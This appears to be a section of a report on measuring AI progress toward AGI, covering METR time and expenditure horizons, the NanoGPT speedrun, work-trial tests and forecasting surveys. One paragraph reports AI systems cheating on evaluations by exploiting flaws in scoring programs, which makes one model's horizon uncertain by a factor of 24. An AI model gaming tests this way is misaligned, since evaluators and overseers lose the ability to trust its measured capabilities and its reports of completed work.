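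METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded.

The AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its probability of success, p, to the task's length, t:

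ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is ln 4, or about 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.386 ÷ β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

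If an AI has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6, its 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter. That makes it about a fifth as long, or about 48 minutes. Real models have similar gaps. METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post from the time, *tdko's shortform*.

### From 30 seconds to a working week

These are the 50% horizons of some leading models. The dates are release dates, except for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is dated May 2026, when METR added it to its chart.

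| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

(GPT-5's figure rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours when METR moved to a larger set of tasks.)

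The Astra figure of a working week is second-hand. It comes from a report in The Information, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR published new results on 20 November in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had also added much longer tasks by then, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

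METR first estimated in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* update of January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November results, or tenfold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had also estimated tenfold growth early in 2026, but forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If the November figure is right, that slowdown hasn't started yet.

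Forecasters who follow this measure closely have underestimated how fast it would rise. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, which is about the length of Astra's working week. By March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

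### Why the measurements broke down in 2026

METR needs both tasks that an AI completes and tasks that it fails in order to locate the point where the AI succeeds half the time. It was running out of tasks that AIs failed. Most tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons for much of 2025.

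Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could set an upper limit on its ability. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra points out that, for the long tasks, METR had estimated human times more often than it had measured them. Lee couldn't tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real, and David Rein of METR said that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

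Cheating made the problem worse. An AI can sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program rather than doing the task. METR looks for such attempts with automated searches and human reviewers, but it then has to decide how to count them. In June, its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure lowers the horizon even though the AI might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the AI with work it didn't do. The 24-fold range is too wide to rank Sol against its rivals, let alone to judge how close it is to human level.

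### Whether longer tasks are harder

Time horizons only make sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that how long a task took people strongly predicted whether models would succeed at it. This is likely because AI agents had more trouble stringing together many actions than performing single steps. METR therefore excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. For example, it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

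Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption using METR's data on 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, so that difficulty could rise faster over some task lengths than others. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did.

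Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes falls within this flat stretch, so the rise probably overstates how much the models improved. The finding gives no similar reason to doubt the growth since then, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that we can't say whether AI ability itself is growing exponentially, because no measure of it has units that represent the same amount anywhere on the scale, as degrees Celsius do for warming. This seems right, and it applies to every measure that uses a score. Each value of a time horizon at least has a practical meaning, since an employer knows what an afternoon of a programmer's work is worth.

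### Whether one horizon applies to other work

The link between task length and difficulty is much weaker outside software. On the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, AI agents' success had almost no relation to how long the work had taken a professional. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differ in length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

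METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no task involves working with others, and few have a penalty for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

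The people METR timed lacked an employee's familiarity with the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A "two-hour task" may therefore take far less than two hours for the person who would normally do it and already knows the code.

In OpenAI's internal data, its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In March the rates were 23% and 13%. If we assume the tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, applying METR's formula to the newer rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, both far shorter than a working week.

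Ramez Naam reaches similar figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, he calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's results to newer models gives horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Even after a tenfold correction, the extrapolated horizons would still be about four and three times longer than his.

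The choice of tasks could explain some of what remains. Employees may give better models harder work, which would hide part of the progress, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so no single time horizon could describe both kinds of work.

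METR's November tests included work that requires judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the AI systems' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train AI on tasks that a program can check, which may be why the software horizon has grown so fast. AGI has to match people across a broad range of work, so the shorter horizons are at least as important as the longest one.

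### What a 50% success rate is worth

An AI that succeeds half the time may not become reliable by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying could not have raised its success rate above about 67%. Someone also has to check which attempt succeeded, and on GDPval's office tasks, checking used up most of the time saved.

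When mistakes have serious consequences, even an 80% success rate is too low. The formula gives our AI with the four-hour horizon a 99% horizon of only about 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. If so, the choice of success rate has little effect on the measured speed of progress, though it greatly affects how long a task a user can safely hand over today.

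The 50% rate is best for comparing models, because it is the easiest point on the curve to measure. It was never meant to show what AI can replace. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

### Comparing AI and people at the same cost

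To calculate a time horizon, evaluators score each attempt as a pass or a fail, with no standard limit on how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) the AI may use. Neither feature mattered much when models soon stopped making progress on a task. Newer models keep making progress for longer, so the token limit can determine the result. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, capped its tests at 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

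In July 2026, METR described several measures that use money instead of time. They all start with two curves that show the score reached at each level of spending, one for people and one for AI. Spending includes wages or AI fees, and ideally the cost of experiments.

- The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the AI still does at least as well as people with the same budget.
- The expenditure saving is the most money that using the AI can save. For each amount spent on AI, take what people would have charged to reach the same score and subtract what the AI cost.
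- The cost ratio at a fixed score is the human cost of reaching that score divided by the AI's.

Suppose that with x dollars, people score x/1000 and the AI scores √x/20. The AI is ahead at first, but each additional dollar raises its score by less. The scores are equal when √x/20 = x/1000, so √x = 50 and the expenditure horizon is $2,500.

People would need 50√x dollars to match the AI's score, so using the AI saves 50√x − x dollars. The saving is greatest when the AI costs $625, for work that people would do for $1,250. Beyond that point, an extra dollar buys more progress from people than from the AI, so a firm would do better to switch to people long before spending $2,500.

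The cost ratio depends on the score:

| Score | Human cost | AI cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500 | $100 | 5 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $400 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | $2,500 | $2,500 | 1 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 |

Anyone could make this AI look five times cheaper than people or twice as expensive just by choosing the score.

METR compares research to picking apples to explain why a firm couldn't double the gain in curves like these by running the AI twice. An AI that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but leaves none there for a second AI to pick.

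### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Expenditure Horizon* (Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) applies the method to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia processors. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, in 82 successive records.

Two prolific contestants estimated that six of their improvements, which together cut training time by 9.8%, took about 140 hours of work, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Cunningham and colleagues also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record, and scaled its estimates up to match the contestants' own. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which they rounded to $2,500.

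The true cost could be much higher. The estimate leaves out around 500 hours that one contestant reported spending over the year on thinking and talking about ideas. That is almost a third of the 1,650 hours that the study attributes to the whole contest.

Six AI models then started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when the researchers reran their solutions, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8, the best, made training about 1.5% faster, while people would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000.

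The size of the horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the wage assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. Cunningham and colleagues say the ranking of models stays roughly the same, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 swap places in the top row. The speedup, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5, is more trustworthy than the horizon because it doesn't depend on the wage assumption.

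The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked how GPT-5.5 had reorganised data loading but rejected tricks fitted too closely to the contest's exact target. He called the AI's changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

Some features of the test probably made the AI look worse than it was. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of most runs' costs, and the researchers think their harness ran experiments inefficiently. Earlier AI systems had also contributed to the starting record, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. But training on this contest would make the models look better, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they do that.

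The test also compares AI working alone with people working alone, although most researchers now work with AI. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. These answers are opinions rather than measurements of output, but they suggest that AI can be very useful to researchers even when it couldn't do their work alone.

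### When AI beats people at every budget

An expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually catch up with the AI, and by October 2026 they no longer did on some tasks. *TasteVal* (2026) tests whether AI can choose good machine-learning experiments. It counts AI fees, processor time at $2.50 an hour and human researchers' pay at $119 an hour as costs. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the human experts at lower cost, so it had no expenditure horizon within the budgets tested. People's results varied a lot, but there was no clear sign that more processor time would have let them overtake the AI.

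The saving can fail in the same way. If a budget of x dollars gives people a score of x/1000 and an AI a score of x/200, the curves never meet after zero. Every dollar spent on the AI saves another $4, so the greatest saving is infinite. But the cost ratio is 5 at every score. METR considers the cost ratio the only one of its human-based measures that remains useful once AI is ahead at every budget.

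Time horizons have a similar limit. If an AI passes every task, the success curve never falls to 50%, and METR has to find longer tasks that people can still complete. The cost ratio remains usable for longer, but only for scores that people can reach at some price. Beyond those scores there is no human cost to divide by, leaving only the AI's own cost for each further improvement.

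## Work trials and forecasting questions as tests for AGI

METR's time and expenditure horizons measure AI on two scales, but METR doesn't say what point on either scale would count as AGI. Pass-or-fail tests need such a point. Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 testing whether AI can do the jobs people are paid for, and Andrew Ng proposed in 2026 that a judge give AI a remote work trial lasting several days. Forecasters also need a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived, because nobody can score their predictions without one. Their median dates currently run from September 2027 to 2098, and much of that range comes from differences in how the rules are worded.

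### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article, Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with the employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. His sample of 22 jobs, taken from a US government website of vacancies called America's Job Bank, includes paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the article's main passage.

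Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of the 22 jobs that machines can do acceptably. If they could do nine, the score would be 41%. A machine that did most of a paralegal's work but failed at the rest would add nothing to the score, because only whole jobs count.

He expected colleagues to object that AI would never automate all those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought "human-level AI" meant, since humans do all of them. But no single human does, and MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) discusses this problem. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested a standard list of economically important jobs, with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a US commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this would be a bit unfair, because probably nobody could pass all the exams. But it argued that some unusually able people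 could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster. If so, the most interesting thing to measure is how quickly the AI learns a new job, and a set of exams doesn't measure that.

Another weakness of exams, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out, is that they were designed to distinguish between human candidates and so take the basic features of human intelligence for granted. A person who passes a bar exam can usually keep track of a case and remember a client. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, according to OpenAI, but had no long-term memory. Davis adds that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of taking over the human part. A dishwashing machine, for example, does most of the washing but would fail at the job of a restaurant dishwasher, who also scrapes plates and carries pans.

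Nilsson later relaxed his test. MIRI quotes him as proposing to check whether we could automate a job, even if nobody has, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear. This keeps laws and slow adoption from affecting the result, but someone must judge whether a machine could do a job it hasn't been given. Lists of jobs also go out of date. America's Job Bank had already closed by the time Nilsson presented the employment test to students at Stanford in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008).

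The test is a poor fit for AGI as most people now use the term. About half of the 22 jobs involve physical work or being there in person, so software that could do every desk job would score only about 50%. The score is also just the fraction of jobs done, so 22 separate programs could pass as easily as one general system, although Nilsson himself wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

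### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a work trial that does include learning. Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, calls it the Turing-AGI Test. It works like this:

1. The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
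2. A judge designs an experience lasting several days, and does not reveal it in advance.
3. The subject goes through the experience using only the computer. It might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout.
4. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng wants the task kept secret mainly because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set that exists beforehand. He also thinks a fixed test set can measure only a narrow part of intelligence, whereas a judge can probe wherever the AI seems weak. He kept the Turing test's probing judge but dropped the deception. In the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test competition, programs could fool judges by imitating human typing errors, which is not a very useful skill.

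Training and feedback are the best part of Ng's trial, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave them out. An AI that forgot Monday's training by Wednesday would fail the trial. Ng's test also compares the AI with humans, which Suleyman's $100,000 business test does not.

But a single trial samples one job. Suppose an AI can do 70% of remote jobs and the judge picks one at random. The AI has a 70% chance of passing, and its developer would then have a certificate of AGI for a system that fails at three jobs in ten. More trials would help:

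| Jobs tried (the AI must pass all of them) | Chance of passing if the AI can do 70% of jobs | Chance of passing if it can do 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% |
| 29 | Under 0.01% | 5% |

An AI would have to pass 29 trials in a row for testers to be 95% confident that it can do at least nine-tenths of remote jobs. Each trial would take several days and require a professional to do the same work for comparison. This would be expensive, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could reasonably pay for it.

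The result also depends on the judge. A judge who knows little about call centres might be satisfied with polite, fluent calls, while an experienced supervisor would notice that the AI had promised refunds the company doesn't give. Ng doesn't explain how to choose judges, how many professionals the AI should compete with, or what to do if two judges disagree.

Finally, the test doesn't measure partial progress. An AI that needed one correction a day and an AI that couldn't open the spreadsheet would both fail. Ng might not mind, since he says it would be good if every system failed, because this would reduce hype and the risk of an investment bubble. That is a reasonable aim for a public competition, but a test that every system fails until one reaches AGI can't show that AGI is getting close. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None of them passed, but the trial was more informative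 because Epoch described where each model fell short.

### How other judges undid earlier claims of human parity

Companies have previously announced that AI matched people, and the results often depended on which people they chose for the comparison. In 2016, Microsoft researchers claimed human parity in transcribing recorded telephone conversations. In the final version of their paper, the system got 5.8% of words wrong on calls between strangers, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. On calls between friends and relatives, which are harder to follow, the system got 11.0% wrong and the transcribers 11.3%.

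Researchers at IBM then remeasured the human baseline. They hired three transcribers and had a fourth person check their work. The best of the three got 5.1% of words wrong on calls between strangers and 6.8% on calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had not changed, but against this baseline, set by different people working more carefully, it was slightly behind on the first kind of call and far behind on the second.

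In 2018, another Microsoft team claimed human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time, and the team defined parity as finding no statistically significant difference between the scores for AI and human translations. Under this definition, careless raters make parity easier to reach, because noisier scores make a significant difference harder to find.

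Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated part of the comparison with professional translators, who saw the AI and human versions side by side. Some judged single sentences and others judged whole documents. These were their preferences when they judged how well each version conveyed the meaning of the Chinese:

| What the translators judged | Preferred AI | No preference | Preferred human |
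|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The preference for human translations of whole documents was statistically significant, but the preference for AI on single sentences could have been due to chance. A sentence can be a good translation by itself but use a different name for a company than an earlier sentence did, and only someone who reads both will notice. When the translators judged how well the English read, they preferred the human version even one sentence at a time, so replacing the crowd workers with translators also mattered.

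Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences were English sentences translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler, and it is easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the AI's. Toral's team found that professional translators saw a wider gap between AI and human work than non-experts did.

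Both systems were very good for their time, and translation has improved greatly since. But the two episodes show that a claim of parity can fail even when nobody finds a mistake in the arithmetic. GDPval avoids the worst of this problem because experienced professionals compare whole files. To avoid it too, Ng's judge would need to look at the whole week's work and know the job well enough to spot what is missing.

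### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast the answers to questions, and it combines their forecasts into a median. Its two main questions about AGI each require a single AI system to pass four tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives the original criteria for what the site now calls a "weakly general" system. Manifold, a rival forecasting site, has a copy of the other question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which gives the criteria for a "general" system.

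| Test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
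| Mathematics or coding | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of a 2015–2020 SAT exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark at the first attempt |
| Games or robotics | Learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions, using suitable robotic equipment |

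In a Winograd schema, the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. In an adversarial Turing test, judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.

The two questions also compare the system with different groups of people. A typical college-educated person should find all the weakly general tests easy, while the general tests need only be possible for at least some humans. Both questions require a unified system. A weakly general system, for instance, should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game, which rules out four specialised programs packaged together.

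Neither question requires the AI to do a job, so passing all eight tests wouldn't show that a system could do accountancy. A system could also do most of the world's office work and still fail because it had no robot arm.

### What the expert surveys ask

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a definition based on jobs. It surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

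- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this very demanding, because failing at a single occupation, however small, disqualifies the system. Fixing the standard at 2025 levels is sensible, since professionals who used AI could otherwise keep raising it. But the cost condition is lenient, because few employers would pay five times an employee's cost for work that was only somewhat better.

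The panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then estimated the year of that agreement, assuming it happened, rather than the year the system would first exist.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016 and asks about AGI in two ways. In the first, "high-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the second, labour becomes fully automatable when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include physical work and depend on what is feasible, whether or not employers have adopted it. Respondents assume that scientific progress continues without major disruption.

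### How much the wording moves the date

These are the latest medians. The first two are from Metaculus, as of late October 2026. The AI Impacts figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Median date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakly general AI system | About 1,800 public forecasters, October 2026 | September 2027 | One system passes all four tests |
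| A general AI system | About 1,900 public forecasters, October 2026 | November 2030 | One system passes all four harder tests, including robotics |
| Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047 | Only if it happens before 2100 |
| Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists | AI experts, April–May 2026 | 2050 | Only if it happens before 2100 |
| Machines can do every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | No major disruption to science |
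| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 | No major disruption to science |

The condition on the panel's dates makes them look earlier than they are. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Given that, the experts put a 50% chance on 2050 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of only 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% at about 2057. (This is rough, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

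The clearest evidence about the effect of wording comes from AI Impacts. Its past surveys randomly assigned respondents a question about either tasks or occupations, so the two groups should have had similar opinions about AI. Yet the forecast date for occupations is 56 years later than the date for tasks.

Respondents gave a later date for machines doing every occupation than for machines doing every task. The date for occupations should be the same or earlier, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in the way they asked probably contribute. One likely cause is the questions that came first. In earlier surveys, people who got the occupations version first estimated dates for particular jobs,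 such as truck driver and surgeon, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. After that, "every occupation" brings to mind the job that seems hardest to automate, while "every task" may bring to mind a long list of ordinary tasks.

The wording has less effect on the early part of the forecast. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 and the same chance of doing every occupation by 2037, ten years later. The 50% dates were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. The wording therefore matters less to someone who mainly cares whether AGI might come soon than to someone who wants a single best guess.

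On Metaculus, the harder criteria add three years and two months to the forecast date. The two questions draw on similar but not identical crowds. The gap was much larger a year earlier, in October 2025. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the page for the current version of the weaker question, then had a median of October 2027, while the median for a general system was June 2033. Over the following year, the date for a general system came forward by two years and seven months, while the date for a weakly general one moved by only about six weeks. The effect of wording therefore varies over time, so one forecast cannot be converted into another by subtracting a fixed number of years.

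Requiring an AI to pass several tests rather than one also delays the forecast date. If an AI had an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by 2030, and the chances were independent, its chance of passing all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice, a system that passes one test is more likely to pass the others, so the chance of passing all four would be higher than that.

### Differences between groups of forecasters

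Forecasts vary with who is asked, even when the question is the same. On AGI, the superforecasters' median is three years earlier than the experts'. The institute also asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate on METR's benchmark. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. That is a spread of nine years, though the two best-informed groups were within three years of each other on both questions.

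The 20 years between the Metaculus date for a general system and the experts' 2050 can't be divided in this way, because the two groups answered different questions and were made up of different kinds of people. The experts had to imagine a system succeeding in every desk job and then their colleagues agreeing that it had. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and people who expect AGI soon may be more eager to forecast it.

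AI Impacts collected its survey answers in December 2024, before most of the progress described in this report, and published them 21 months later. The date for every task had already moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so a survey today would probably give an earlier one. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. It believes that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

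The panel's experts may also be too conservative. In April and May 2026 they predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Other forecasts of time horizons have also been too low, though one low forecast on a software benchmark doesn't prove that 2050 is too late for every desk job.

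Some forecasts have also been too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for a weakly general system, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 has passed, and the question is still open. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecaster, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. Similar caution seems right for every row of the table above.

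### When one criterion is met or goes out of date

People dispute whether AI has already passed most of the weakly general tests. In February 2026, the business school professor Ethan Mollick claimed that only the Atari game was left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT.

Each of these is doubtful under the original wording:

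- The best-known evidence for GPT-4.5 is a 2025 experiment in which people took it for the human in 73% of conversations. Those conversations lasted five minutes, and the interrogators were students and online volunteers. Metaculus's administrators interpret the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.
- GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas, but only about 78% on WinoGrande, the harder version that the question gives as an example. Even GPT-4 scored 87.5%.
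- GPT-4 did well enough on SAT mathematics. But its developer trained it on a vast amount of text from the internet, which very probably included more than ten SAT exams.

Newer models could surely do better on the first two, but better models won't help with the third. A developer would have to deliberately remove SAT exams from the training data, and hardly anyone has a reason to do that for a forecasting question. If the judges strictly enforced the limit on SAT exams in training data, an AI could do every job in the world and still not count as weakly general.

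The Turing test criterion has also deteriorated, because nobody runs the competition any more. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* had to reconstruct the format from archived web pages. It considers this criterion the hardest of the four because no other has an opponent trying to make the AI fail. Mollick thinks AI has already met it, and the two disagree about how strict the competition would have been.

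When a rule requires an AI to pass every test, the date depends on whichever test is passed last. For the weaker question, that could be Montezuma's Revenge, and an AI might fail it only because nobody has bothered to try. GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar puzzle games very well, which makes the Atari game look like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2020, but a good ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't meet the requirement to explore 24 rooms.

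Forecasters seem to suspect that a qualifying system may already exist. A quarter of the probability in the October forecast falls before 24 September 2026, a month before the date of the forecast. This is possible because the question dates the event from the first public description of a system that the judges later accept, so a model announced in September could still turn out to have been the first. Some of that probability may also come from people who haven't updated their forecasts.

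Tests chosen long in advance often measure less than people hoped. MIRI recalls that in 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence. Machines beat the best human players about twenty years later but could do almost nothing else. A rule with four criteria is less vulnerable to this problem than a rule with one, as long as the criteria don't all fail in the same way.

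### A fixed rule or a panel's judgement

A panel of experts could instead decide whether a system is AGI. The panel could ignore a missing Atari score, or notice that a system had passed every test but still couldn't do a day's work. OpenAI and Microsoft chose a panel for their contract but never published its criteria.

A panel's verdict depends on its members, and AI researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, while 52.4% thought it would need a fundamental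 breakthrough. If all the respondents voted on whether AGI exists today, the majority would say no, but a jury of five drawn at random from them would have about an 8% chance of saying yes by majority vote. The poll is small, and we don't know how well it represents the field.

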